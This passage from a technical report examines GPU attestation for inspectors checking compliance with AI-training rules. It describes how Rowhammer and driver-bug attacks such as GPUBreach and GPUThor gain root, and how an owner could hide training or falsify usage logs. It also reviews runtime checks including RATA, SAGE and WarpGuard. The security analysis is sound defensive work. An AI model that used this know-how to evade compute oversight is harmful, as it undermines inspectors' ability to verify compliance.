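Y and G are both matrix products, so one general-purpose library program can compute either. The final line only scales one set of numbers and subtracts it from another, which a general library can also do. An owner who wanted to hide a training job could assemble it from programs like these. The job would probably run slower, but every hash would belong to a standard library.

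If the learning rate is set to zero, the same programs run in the same order on the same data, but the weights stay at 3 and 4 and the model learns nothing. The application passes the learning rate as an argument, and a program's hash does not cover its arguments. The hash also does not cover the data or the starting weights, so the same set of programs could train a model to sort photographs of birds or to write malicious software. Counting training operations needs some other method, because the hash does not show how many times a program ran.

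Hashing the inputs along with the code would help with inference, where the weights stay fixed and the model's developer could publish their hash. This is harder with training, because the weights change at every step and nobody can publish the expected values without doing the training first. An inspector could collect hashes of the weights as the job proceeds, but would have to repeat some of the computation to check them.

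An attacker can manipulate a GPU's computation even when the list of approved programs is complete. In Lindenmeier and colleagues' main example, a robot has several legitimate image-recognition models, and an attacker makes it run the wrong one in place of its obstacle detector. The substitute's hash is on the approved list, but the model reports a clear path on most inputs. To detect the substitution, a verifier needs to know which program the application should have launched at that point, and that information is on the CPU side.

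They also describe attacks on the launch settings, which determine how many copies of the program run in parallel. Launching the same program with 1,000 blocks of 256 threads starts 256,000 threads, while launching it with 10 blocks of the same size starts 2,560. Some programs also use the block size to decide how many times to repeat a loop or which part of memory to read, so changing it can change the result as well as the amount of work.

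It is also unclear which component should compute the hash. The CUDA software and the driver can identify which bytes are a program, but they run on the CPU, outside the GPU's attestation. The copy engine is inside the GPU and handles the decrypted bytes. But if Gu and colleagues are right about the route, it moves programs and model weights in the same way, so another component would have to identify the programs. If the driver does this, the hash is only as reliable as the driver.

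Compilation at launch raises a similar problem. A relying party could ask for a hash of the PTX, but would then have to trust the compiler on the CPU to translate it faithfully. A hash of the native code avoids this, but the native code can vary with the compiler version and the type of GPU, so one program would need many reference values. Some machine-learning frameworks also generate new GPU programs while the application runs, to fit the sizes of a model's matrices. Nobody could publish hashes of these programs in advance without predicting exactly what the framework would produce.

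Nvidia GPUs do not strictly separate code from data. Many CPUs can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but Lindenmeier and colleagues note that Nvidia GPU memory has no such permission setting. An application can therefore fill ordinary writable memory with instructions and have the GPU execute them. A check that hashed only what the application loaded as a program would miss these instructions, because they reached the GPU as data.

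## GPUBreach and other compromises of a GPU after boot

The hardware lock that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe may keep the GPU's firmware code unchanged until the next reset, but the GPU also depends on a lot of memory that has to change while it runs. An attacker who can alter that memory may gain control of the GPU without changing the firmware code.

| Memory | Why it has to stay writable | What an attacker could gain by changing it |
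|---|---|---|
| GPU page tables | The driver updates them as programs request and release memory | Access to other programs' memory |
| The driver's data structures, on the CPU's side | The driver tracks requests there, and the GPU leaves messages in some of them | Control of the operating system |
| The firmware's working memory | The firmware processes a constant stream of commands | Control of genuine firmware |
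| Ordinary GPU memory | It holds GPU programs, model weights, inputs and results | False results |

Most of the attacks below target page tables. Programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical addresses, the real locations in memory, by looking them up in a page table. The table has one entry for each block, or page, of memory. Each process has its own tables, which list only its own pages, so it can't address another process's memory. This keeps two programs on the same GPU apart only as long as neither can write to the tables.

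### Rowhammer on a graphics card

Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Opening a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program opens the same rows often enough, a nearby cell can lose its charge before the next routine refresh, which flips a bit in a row that the program never wrote to and may have no permission to use. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation graphics cards, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds.

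This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers described it for CPU memory in 2014. Memory makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers then learned to evade those circuits by opening many decoy rows.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, brought the technique to Nvidia's separate graphics cards. They flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, which made a machine-learning model less accurate. Flipping a bit in a model's weights can spoil its answers, but it gives the attacker little control and doesn't let them read anything.

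### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto used similar flips to take over the card's whole memory. Their attacker has no special rights and can only run ordinary GPU programs. The paper received a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The attack is possible because Nvidia GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, on the same chips as users' data. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 12, or 1100 in binary. If Rowhammer flips the second 1 to a 0, the entry becomes 1000 and points to page 8. Page 8 will usually be useless to the attacker, but if it contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can write to that table as if it were ordinary data. The program can then reach any page in the GPU's memory by filling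 in new entries.

Much of the paper explains how to get page tables into the right places. The researchers did this by studying how Nvidia's driver allocates memory, which Nvidia does not document. They then demonstrated what an attacker could do with the resulting access.

GPUBreach describes an attack that stole secret keys from cuPQC, Nvidia's library for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. A key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, so the attacker has to read the right page at the right moment. The attack succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Model weights were easier to steal in one respect, because a language-model server keeps them in memory for as long as it runs.

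The researchers also changed a GPU program after it had loaded. Nvidia's cuBLAS library performs the matrix calculations in many machine-learning programs. The researchers disabled one of the 5,436 branch instructions, which decide what the program does next, in the version they examined. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among the 1,000 categories. The paper's introduction rounds this to 0%. The models still ran at nearly the same speed and gave answers in the correct form.

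A check of the model's weights would have found nothing wrong, because the weights had not changed. Nvidia could in principle add a hash of each GPU program at loading to its report, but that would also have missed the change, which came after loading.

### From the GPU to root on the host

A GPU can read and write parts of the CPU's memory directly. Servers have an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which restricts each device to certain regions of that memory to limit the damage a faulty or malicious device could do. When the IOMMU is on, a compromised GPU can reach only the CPU memory that the GPU driver has set aside for communicating with it.

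Lin, Yan and colleagues based their attack on that permitted region, where the GPU's control hardware leaves messages for the driver. The driver is written as if only that hardware could write these messages, so it doesn't check values such as a message's length before using them. But an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also write to the region. A false length then makes the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own memory past the end of the destination. Since the driver runs in the kernel, the attacker can use this error to become root, the user with full control of the machine.

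The researchers found dozens of places where the driver trusts data from the GPU in this way. Some have checks, but only in the debug version of the driver. The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, and the weakness was in the software that read the permitted memory.

The attack works only if error correction is off and the attacker has learned certain kernel addresses through another leak. The GPU needs a reset afterwards, although the operating system remains stable. The driver flaws do not depend on the card and were present in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The researchers could not produce real bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card, but they reached root on both by simulating them.

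### What a fresh attestation report would show

The GPUBreach experiments did not include an attestation check. They used an A6000, which is from the generation before Hopper, and Nvidia introduced GPU confidential computing with Hopper, as Gu and colleagues describe. We can still work out what an H100's attestation report would contain after a similar attack.

Suppose an H100 boots at 8:00, and an attacker corrupts a page table at 11:00 and has root on the host by 11:05. At 11:10 a relying party sends a new nonce. The firmware records are the same as at 8:00 because the firmware has not changed. Page tables change whenever a program requests memory, so Nvidia could not publish an expected value for them, and the GPU's report does not cover the host's operating system. The relying party should therefore see a new signature over the old measurements, unless the GPU's event log records a memory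 error.

If the owner resets the GPU at noon, the chip measures its firmware again and gets the same values. The GPU is now clean because the reset removed the corrupted table, but the attacker may still have root access on the host.

A successful attack on the contents of a GPU's memory would probably not cause a mismatch, even though a harmless repair to the same memory, like the one in NVIDIA's advisory, can cause one.

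Lin, Yan and colleagues mark it as unknown whether GPUBreach would work in confidential mode. The mode supports the memory-management feature that their exploit needs, but it also poses several obstacles. Nvidia assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine (VM), so an attacker from another company would not be running programs on it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies for confidential VMs, let the GPU access only the memory pages that the VM has marked as shared.

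That second restriction resembles the IOMMU's, and GPUBreach got past the IOMMU by using memory that the GPU was allowed to reach. Encryption looks like a better defence. According to Gu and colleagues, separate session keys protect the messages between the driver and the GSP, the processor that controls the chip. An attacker who could write to the shared buffer but didn't have the key could not forge a message that the driver would accept, so the published exploit would probably fail. But Gu and colleagues also found unprotected queue entries elsewhere in shared memory, so a variant of the exploit might still work.

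Suppose an inspector and a GPU's owner agree on a confidential VM containing a program that logs how the GPU is used. The owner may submit GPU programs to the VM but has no administrator rights inside it. An attack like GPUBreach, if it worked there, would give the owner root access to the VM and let them edit the log. Neither the GPU's report nor the CPU's record of what the VM contained when it started would change.

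Even an attack by a stranger would make it harder to establish who was responsible for forbidden training. The GPUs' owner could blame an intruder, and boot measurements could neither confirm nor refute this.

### The other attacks, and error correction

Two other teams presented similar attacks at the same symposium, GDDRHammer and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues). Both corrupt the GPU's address translation to gain access to all of its memory, then continue into the CPU's memory. GDDRHammer alters an entry within a page table, while GeForge alters an entry one level higher, which points to a page table. According to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the workstation card.

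GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the CPU's memory only if the IOMMU is off, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *GPUThor* that Ubuntu systems commonly leave it off by default. GPUBreach's main advance over these two is that it works with the IOMMU on.

GPUThor also comes from Toronto, and three of its four authors worked on GPUBreach or GPUHammer. It hammers the chosen rows much more intensively than the earlier attacks did. The table uses the team's comparison of bit flips, which was made with error correction off.

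| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Furthest result | Root with the IOMMU on | Works with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Lower model accuracy | Not shown | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host's memory | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | Yes, after one rare kind of error | Yes |

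GPUThor's figure for the A6000 means that about one bit in 75,000 flipped. The worst card, an RTX A5000, had 377,552 flips per gigabyte.

The last column is about error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. Users of GDDR6 cards can switch it on, but it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows the card by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

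From their experiments, Lin, Qu and colleagues infer that the A6000 adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. What happens next depends on how many bits flip in the same block:

- If one bit flips, the hardware corrects it, and the attack achieves nothing.
- If two bits flip, the hardware detects the error but can't repair it. It stops all GPU programs, but only after up to 10 milliseconds, and until then they can go on using the corrupted data.
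- If three bits flip, the hardware can mistake them for a single error. It then "corrects" a fourth bit that was fine, counts the error as repaired, and lets the program continue.

With ECC on, the researchers hammered four of the A6000's memory banks and found 94 double errors, 26 of them usable in an attack, and one triple error. A double error gave them root if the IOMMU was off, since the last steps took less than a millisecond. The triple error gave them root even with the IOMMU on, because the program never stopped and they could finish the attack as GPUBreach does. Finding a usable error took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

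One triple error in four banks of one card is weak evidence about how often this attack would work elsewhere. But an attacker needs only one such error, and can take their time searching for it on a card they choose or a machine they rent long-term.

Error counters, which are separate from the attestation report, can reveal the attack. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, or for the GPU retiring damaged rows of memory. However, Lin, Qu and colleagues report that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple error does not cause the GPU to retire a row. An attacker who has gained root access could presumably also falsify the figures that the driver passes on, so an inspector would want to obtain them another way.

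### High-bandwidth memory

The H100 and most other data-centre AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. Because these are DRAM chips, Rowhammer could occur there too. Olgun and colleagues found Rowhammer bit flips in HBM2 chips in 2023, but they used a laboratory board that gave them direct control over the memory. An attacker on a GPU has to access the memory through the GPU's caches and memory controllers.

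None of these teams has shown a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on one such card, an A30 with HBM2, and saw no bit flips. They also saw none on several newer cards with other memory, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each card, using patterns they had developed for a different kind of memory. They acknowledge that the cards may not be vulnerable, or that flipping bits in them may only require a more sophisticated pattern.

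HBM3, which many H100s use, has additional error correction inside the memory chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that this feature is enabled automatically on Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it. It should make attacks harder, but other researchers have defeated on-chip correction in DDR5, a type of CPU memory. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, Nvidia's notice on Rowhammer suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

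A cloud customer with an H100 can reasonably regard Rowhammer as a minor risk today. But an inspector may have to rely on the same chips for years, and Rowhammer attacks on GPUs have improved quickly. In little more than a year, the number of bit flips that researchers could produce on the A6000 rose by a factor of about 7,000, and ECC stopped being a sufficient defence.

### Nvidia's response

After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended turning on ECC in a July 2025 security notice. Lin, Yan and colleagues reported GPUBreach to Nvidia on 11 November 2025, and the company replied that it might update the notice. They also informed Google, which paid them a $600 reward. The GPUThor team reported its results on 29 April 2026 and, at Nvidia's request, kept them private until late August.

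The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August and that the exploit code will become public on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarised the notice for its members. Nvidia now advises using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre products where security matters more. Nvidia also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That seems too optimistic for the triple error, which gave root access even with the IOMMU on, though such errors were very rare.

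According to the OSG summary, a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, and nobody has assigned it a CVE number, the usual identifier for a known vulnerability. Rowhammer complicates attestation because it is a weakness in the memory chips, so there is no bad firmware version whose reference values Nvidia could withdraw. A relying party could refuse whole models of card, or demand proof that ECC was on. A boot report could in principle include that setting, but after GPUThor it would not be enough to show that the card was safe from Rowhammer.

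Lin, Yan and colleagues suggest three changes that would remove more of the problem. The driver could keep page tables well away from users' data, and it could check every number it receives from the GPU. Each page-table entry could also carry a cryptographic code that would let the hardware detect a flipped bit. The driver changes could come in an ordinary update, but the codes would probably need new hardware.

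### Bugs in signed drivers and firmware

An attacker does not need Rowhammer if the driver has a bug that an ordinary program can trigger. The driver runs with full kernel privileges and accepts complicated requests from any user of the GPU, so a mistake in how it handles memory can be as useful to an attacker as a bit flipped by Rowhammer.

Nvidia fixes such mistakes regularly. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) covers one set of fixes, including some to the Linux driver. In May, Nvidia fixed another 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists the most serious, CVE-2026-24187, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. It is a "use-after-free" bug in the Linux driver, meaning the driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. If an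 attacker can fill that memory with their own data in the meantime, the driver will act on that data. The attacker may then be able to, for example, run their own code or gain higher privileges.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes another of the May flaws, which is in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel and could give a user improper access to GPU resources. The 18 May advisory from OSG (2026) lists R535, R580 and R595 as affected Linux branches of the driver. None of these sources describes an actual attack, so the severity scores indicate only what could happen.

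Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the operating system checks a driver's signature before loading it. That check doesn't help here because Nvidia had signed the flawed drivers too. The GPUBreach flaws, for example, were present in a long series of official releases.

An intruder could use the flaw in one of these drivers to take over a server's kernel before anyone has announced the flaw. The GPU's attestation report would have the same driver version and firmware measurements before and after the intrusion. When the owner later installed the repaired driver and restarted the server, the driver version in the report would change, and the firmware measurements probably would too, because each driver release brings its own GPU firmware.

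Once Nvidia has published a fix, requiring a minimum driver version prevents future attacks through that flaw, but it doesn't show whether someone used the flaw earlier. Having the CPU measure the driver file wouldn't show this either, because the attack changes the running driver, not the file.

A bug in the GPU's own firmware would be more serious. The GSP handles a large set of commands from the driver. Because its firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues write only that it "may" check what it receives. If the firmware mishandled one of those commands, as the driver mishandled message lengths, an attacker could change the firmware's working memory and redirect its execution. This would not require breaking the lock on the code or changing what Nvidia had signed, so the hashes would still match.

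The attestation key would also stay the same, because the chip derives it from the firmware as loaded. An attacker who reached the part of the firmware that signs reports could probably sign any measurements they liked, which would make a fresh report worthless. If the attacker reached only some other part, the signing process would remain intact but would keep reporting the values stored at boot.

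Customers' own GPU programs can contain memory errors too. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite several studies in which a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, let an attacker redirect a GPU program or tamper with a model. Nvidia GPUs execute instructions from ordinary writable memory, which makes such errors easier to exploit. An attacker might only need to send the program a carefully chosen input. The attack would not change the report, because the report does not cover GPU programs.

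### Leftover and shared memory

Some attacks only read memory that another program has used. In 2014, Lee and colleagues recovered web pages from leftover GPU memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf reconstructed a language model's answers. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast working memory, and the affected chips did not clear it between programs, so a second user's program could read what the model had left there. The flaw affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find it on Nvidia's.

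LeftoverLocals is now mainly of historical interest, but the same problem arises on any shared GPU. In Nvidia's confidential mode, one VM has the whole GPU, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a start-up and shutdown sequence that clears the GPU's state before the VM closes. If the clearing failed, the next customer might find the previous one's data. The attestation report would not show the failure, because the firmware's hash would be the same whether or not it had cleared the memory properly.

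Companies also divide one GPU among several users at the same time. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each user a partition with its own compute units and share of memory. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests how separate these partitions are by studying the caches that hold recent page-table lookups. If two partitions share such a cache, a program in one can fill it or leave it alone, and a program in the other can measure whether its own lookups become slower. The two programs can then communicate, with slow lookups standing for 1 and fast ones for 0, although the partitioning should prevent this. Gu and colleagues list this channel among the known isolation problems of Nvidia GPUs.

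Lin, Yan and colleagues later used the same analysis of Nvidia's address translation for GPUBreach. They found that their attack applies where users take turns on a GPU, and where Nvidia's Multi-Process Service runs their programs side by side without separate partitions. They did not establish whether it can cross from one partition to another.

A cache channel leaves the attestation report unchanged because both programs use the hardware as Nvidia designed it. This is serious for a customer with secrets to protect. It should matter less to an inspector looking for unauthorised training, because a channel that sends bits by timing cache lookups is probably much too slow to carry the gradients of a large training job.

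## Measuring again at run time: RATA, SAGE and Honeycomb

A relying party could ask for new measurements of the running system instead of using the ones from boot. The simplest way is to measure the code again at regular intervals. This detects an intruder who stays, but misses an intruder who arrives after one measurement and leaves before the next.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon worked out what it would cost to catch every such visit on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer with a few kilobytes of memory. Hashing 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million processor cycles, or roughly half a second at 8 MHz. Suppose malware needs one million cycles to infect the device, do its work and delete itself. The device then can't run its normal program for more than one million cycles between measurements, so the normal program gets at most

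1 / (1 + 3.6) = 21.7%

of the processor's time. Malware that only had to switch on one output would need far fewer cycles, which would leave even less time for the normal program.

Measuring at unpredictable times uses fewer resources but detects only some temporary infections. If a device measures itself at a random moment each minute and malware stays for six seconds at a time, each infection has a 10% chance of being detected. Over twenty infections, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

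These odds are better for an inspector, because a large training run lasts for weeks and random hourly measurements would be very unlikely to miss it. On an H100, however, measuring more often would not help, because the chip signs the values it stored at boot, and none of them covers GPU programs.

### RATA: recording the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's design, RATA, has the hardware record when program memory last changed. A small circuit monitors the processor's memory signals and records any write to program memory in a protected field. Software can read this field, but any attempt to write to it resets the device. The device includes the field in the memory it hashes for attestation. Malware can restore the original program before the next check, but the circuit records that write too.

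One variant stores the time of the last change. If the owner last updated the program on 1 March and the stored date is 9 March, someone has changed the program since. This variant needs a secure clock that agrees with the verifier's, which most cheap microcontrollers don't have.

The other variant uses the verifier's nonce instead of a clock. Suppose the verifier sends the nonce 5831 on Monday, in the first check after a software update. The circuit has detected the update, so it stores 5831 in the field. On Tuesday the verifier sends 2264. If nothing has changed since Monday's check, the field still contains 5831. If malware was installed and then removed in between, the circuit replaces 5831 with 2264. The verifier then knows that program memory changed after Monday's check, but not exactly when.

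In this variant, the device must check that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise malware could finish its work and then send the device a request with the old nonce 5831 to restore the expected value in the field.

Both variants also update the field at every restart, because someone could reprogram the device through a cable. An ordinary power cut would therefore be hard to distinguish from a brief infection.

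The researchers built RATA on an open-source version of the MSP430, a Texas Instruments microcontroller. Together with the attestation system it extends, the clock variant adds 1.4% to the chip's logic and registers. The nonce variant adds 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers. RATA doesn't slow the device down and can save time. Once the verifier knows what is in program memory, the device only needs to attest the 32-byte field, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 kilobytes.

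RATA suits microcontrollers because they keep their program in a separate memory and run code only from there. That memory should change only during an update, so any other write is suspicious. An Nvidia GPU runs programs from ordinary writable memory and receives new ones all the time, so the last change would nearly always be recent.

A similar circuit might work for the small processors inside the GPU, whose firmware code should stay the same until the next reset. It would give the relying party evidence that Nvidia's hardware lock had held. But RATA does not cover data memory, so it would not detect corrupted page tables or changes to the firmware's working memory.

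### SAGE: a checksum against the clock

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) checks a GPU without a secret key in the GPU's hardware. Its verifier runs in a CPU enclave, a protected area that the operating system can't read or alter. The verifier sends the GPU a small checking program and a nonce. The program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the nonce, and returns the result. The verifier computes the same checksum and accepts the GPU's result only if it matches and arrives in time.

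The verifier needs a time limit because an attacker can produce a correct answer with altered code. The attacker keeps a clean copy of the checking program and reads from it whenever the checksum should read an altered location. But the checksum reads memory in an order that depends on the nonce, so the attacker has to inspect every read, and the verifier detects the delay caused by the extra instructions.

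This works only if nobody can compute the checksum faster than the honest program, since an attacker could use the time saved to hide the extra instructions. The honest program therefore has to occupy the whole GPU. In the *SAGE* preprint, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) report generating native GPU instructions directly because Nvidia's compiler produced much slower code. They tested the result on an A100, a data-centre GPU from the generation before the H100.

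The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. The researchers set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds.

Adding one no-op instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop raised the shortest time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. About 0.5% of runs of the unmodified program also exceed the limit, and the verifier has to repeat them.

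The tested version lacked one of SAGE's main protections, which weakens this result. An attacker can also run an altered checking program while computing the checksum over an untouched copy elsewhere. To prevent this, the full design has the checking program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The GPU then has to keep reloading instructions, which limited the program to 75% of the chip's peak performance and left idle time that an attacker could use. The researchers restored full performance by adding an inner loop, but the CPU then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to compute the expected checksum. They believe Nvidia could solve the problem, for example by adding an instruction that clears the instruction cache.

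After a successful check, the enclave and the checking program agree on a secret key. In the preprint's design, the checking program then hashes the user's GPU program, and the verifier compares the hash with the expected one. The checking program starts the user's program directly, so an attacker can't substitute another program between the hashing and the launch.

The user's program then runs at its normal speed. Multiplying two large matrices took about 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, but the check beforehand took 757 million. The preprint's design requires a new check for every program, so the checks for 1,000 launches would take more than eight minutes. The 2023 version seems to avoid this by leaving the checking program on the GPU, where it accepts further programs that the enclave has encrypted with the shared key.

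SAGE's assumptions suit a customer better than an inspector. The verifier has to know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and trust the GPU's firmware. The 2023 version considers only remote attackers, who can change software but not hardware. A dishonest owner could forward the nonce to a faster GPU in a neighbouring server. A GPU that was just 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds, ample time for a message to cross a data centre and return. The preprint suggests shortening the check until the network delay exceeds the time saved, which becomes harder as the other GPU gets faster.

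### Honeycomb: checking a program before it runs

Honeycomb (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is designed to let several customers who don't trust each other share one GPU. It analyses what a GPU program could do before letting it run. Its validator reads the program's native instructions and tries to prove that each one can access only permitted regions of memory.

Suppose a program fills an array with four-byte numbers, and each thread writes one of them to

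address = start + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number).

If the program runs with 10 blocks of 256 threads, the block numbers go from 0 to 9 and the thread numbers from 0 to 255. The last number written therefore begins 4 × (256 × 9 + 255) = 10,236 bytes after the start and ends within the first 10,240 bytes. If the application owns that much memory, every write is safe. With an eleventh block, the same program would write outside its memory, so a separate monitor also checks the launch settings.

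Many GPU programs calculate addresses in this regular way because it makes them fast. A program that takes an address from its input is harder to validate, since its input isn't available in advance. It needs an added instruction that checks the address at run time. Honeycomb won't launch a program that has neither a proof nor such a check. It also won't launch one that could write outside its own private region, for instance into the areas Honeycomb uses to pass data between applications.

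Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card. The two neural networks they used for inference, ResNet18 and BERT, needed no added checks. BERT and NanoGPT, a program that trains small language models, ran about 2% slower. Users don't have to trust the compiler, which has about two million lines of code, because the validator reads the finished instructions. They don't have to trust the GPU driver either, because one monitor in each application's confidential VM and another around the driver check the commands that reach the GPU. Users have to trust one-eighteenth as much code as on a comparable Linux system.

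The proof holds only if memory keeps what programs write to it. Mai and colleagues assume that nobody can corrupt the GPU's own memory, but Rowhammer can corrupt it on some Nvidia cards. A Rowhammer program needs to access only its own memory, so the validator would not reject it.

### Control-flow attestation

An attacker can also misuse a program without altering its code. When a program calls a function, it stores the address where it should continue afterwards. A buffer overflow can overwrite this return address, so the GPU jumps to another part of the same program. An attacker can chain such jumps to run existing instructions in a harmful order without changing the program's hash.

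Control-flow attestation detects this by logging the path that a program takes. Before the program runs, the verifier maps its basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) and the permitted jumps between them. The device then sends its log, and the verifier looks for jumps that are not on the map. Researchers have developed this method for CPUs since 2016. Some CPUs have hardware that records branches, which can keep the slowdown below 5%, but Nvidia has not publicly released a similar feature for its GPUs.

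GPUs also produce far more to log. An A100 can hold 216 blocks of 1,024 threads at once, or 221,184 threads. Suppose each thread passes through 1,000 basic blocks, and each log entry takes 16 bytes. A single launch would then produce

221,184 × 1,000 × 16 bytes ≈ 3.5 gigabytes.

Lindenmeier and colleagues' WarpGuard reduces the amount of logged data by a factor of up to 32. They present it as the first system to attest the paths of CPU and GPU programs together. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore needs only one log entry per warp, unless a branch splits the warp, in which case each part logs its own path. This would cut the 3.5 gigabytes to about 111 megabytes. But one of their benchmarks still produced 2.52 billion entries, or about 40 gigabytes.

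In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU, WarpGuard made a set of standard benchmarks between 2.4 and 128 times slower when it logged every basic block. For eight neural networks, logging only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so dedicated hardware might be much faster.

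The researchers also reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues that overwrites a return address so that the GPU enters a function it should never run. The map included the function's blocks, because the function was part of the program, but not the jump into it, so the verifier reported a violation.

WarpGuard does not cover code that an attacker writes into memory and runs, or programs that a framework generates at run time. It also first stores the log in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter it before the CPU collects it. Smaller batches leave less time for this.

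WarpGuard's record of launches may be more useful to an inspector than its log of branches. For each launch, the record contains a hash of the GPU program, the number of blocks and threads, and the place in the CPU application that requested the launch. The prototype's hash is too weak for this purpose because it uses a fast 64-bit function that was not designed to resist forgery, but a stronger function would be easy to substitute. The bigger problem is that WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA software, all of which the owner controls.

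### Other recent designs for GPUs

*Protected-Site Control-Flow Integrity for CUDA SASS Binaries* (Igor Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a second system, WarpGuard, which blocks hijacked jumps instead of logging them. It checks return addresses and other jump targets just before the GPU uses them, but only in places where the valid targets can be determined from the native code. An attacker can still swap one valid target for another.

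His survey of compiled GPU code also suggests that many programs are not exposed to this kind of attack. Of 125 pieces of code, 86 had no returns or variable jump targets to hijack, often because the compiler had copied small functions into the code that called them. These figures come from his own test collection, so the share in commercial software may differ.

*CuSafe* acts earlier in the attack by checking a program's memory accesses as they happen. It can therefore catch the faulty write itself, including one that would corrupt only data. It slowed 44 test programs, including the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, by an average of 13%. Some real services could accept that slowdown, but *CuSafe* checks for programming errors and does not produce evidence for a remote relying party.

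*ShadowScope* (2025) compares side-channel signals (indirect traces of a GPU's activity) with those from earlier runs known to be good. It detected four types of attack at rates of up to 100%, and a version with added hardware slowed programs by 4.6%. The approach needs a recorded pattern for each trusted program, which would be difficult for an inspector to get if the owner wrote the programs. Nvidia's confidential mode also turns off the performance counters, an obvious source of such signals.

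### What the designs detect

In the table, "WarpGuard" is the system by Lindenmeier and colleagues.

| Design | Altered program code | Existing code in the wrong order | Corrupted data | Unaltered program with a harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATA | Detects it, even if the attacker has restored the original | No | No | Only if it is not the expected program |
| SAGE | Detects it before the program starts | No | Protects data on its way to the GPU, but not from errors in the program | Only if its hash is not the expected one |
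| Honeycomb | Admits it if its memory accesses are safe | Stops other GPU programs from causing it | Stops other GPU programs from causing it, except through Rowhammer | No |
| WarpGuard | Detects it at launch | Detects it | No | Only if it is not approved for that launch |

The last column matters most for a rule about AI training. Honeycomb admitted NanoGPT, a training program, because its memory accesses were safe. That was the right result for Honeycomb's purpose, but a training program's memory accesses can be safe whether or not the training is allowed.

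The designs that compare hashes could reject a training program that was not on an approved list, but not a job built from approved library programs. Hashes also don't show how long a job ran. WarpGuard's launch records would, because a job that ran for a month instead of a day would produce about thirty times as many. An inspector could use those records to estimate how much computation a job did, if the owner had not tampered with the CPU software that writes them.

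## An eight-GPU server: switches, NVLink and management controllers

Large models rarely fit on one GPU. A common way to use several together is Nvidia's HGX H100, a board with eight H100 GPUs to which server makers add their own CPUs, memory and network cards. Four NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, so any GPU can send data to any other without involving the CPU.

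Each part in the table can affect a computation on this server or expose its data.

| Component | Why it matters | Evidence about its state |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | They do the computation and hold the model | One report from each GPU |
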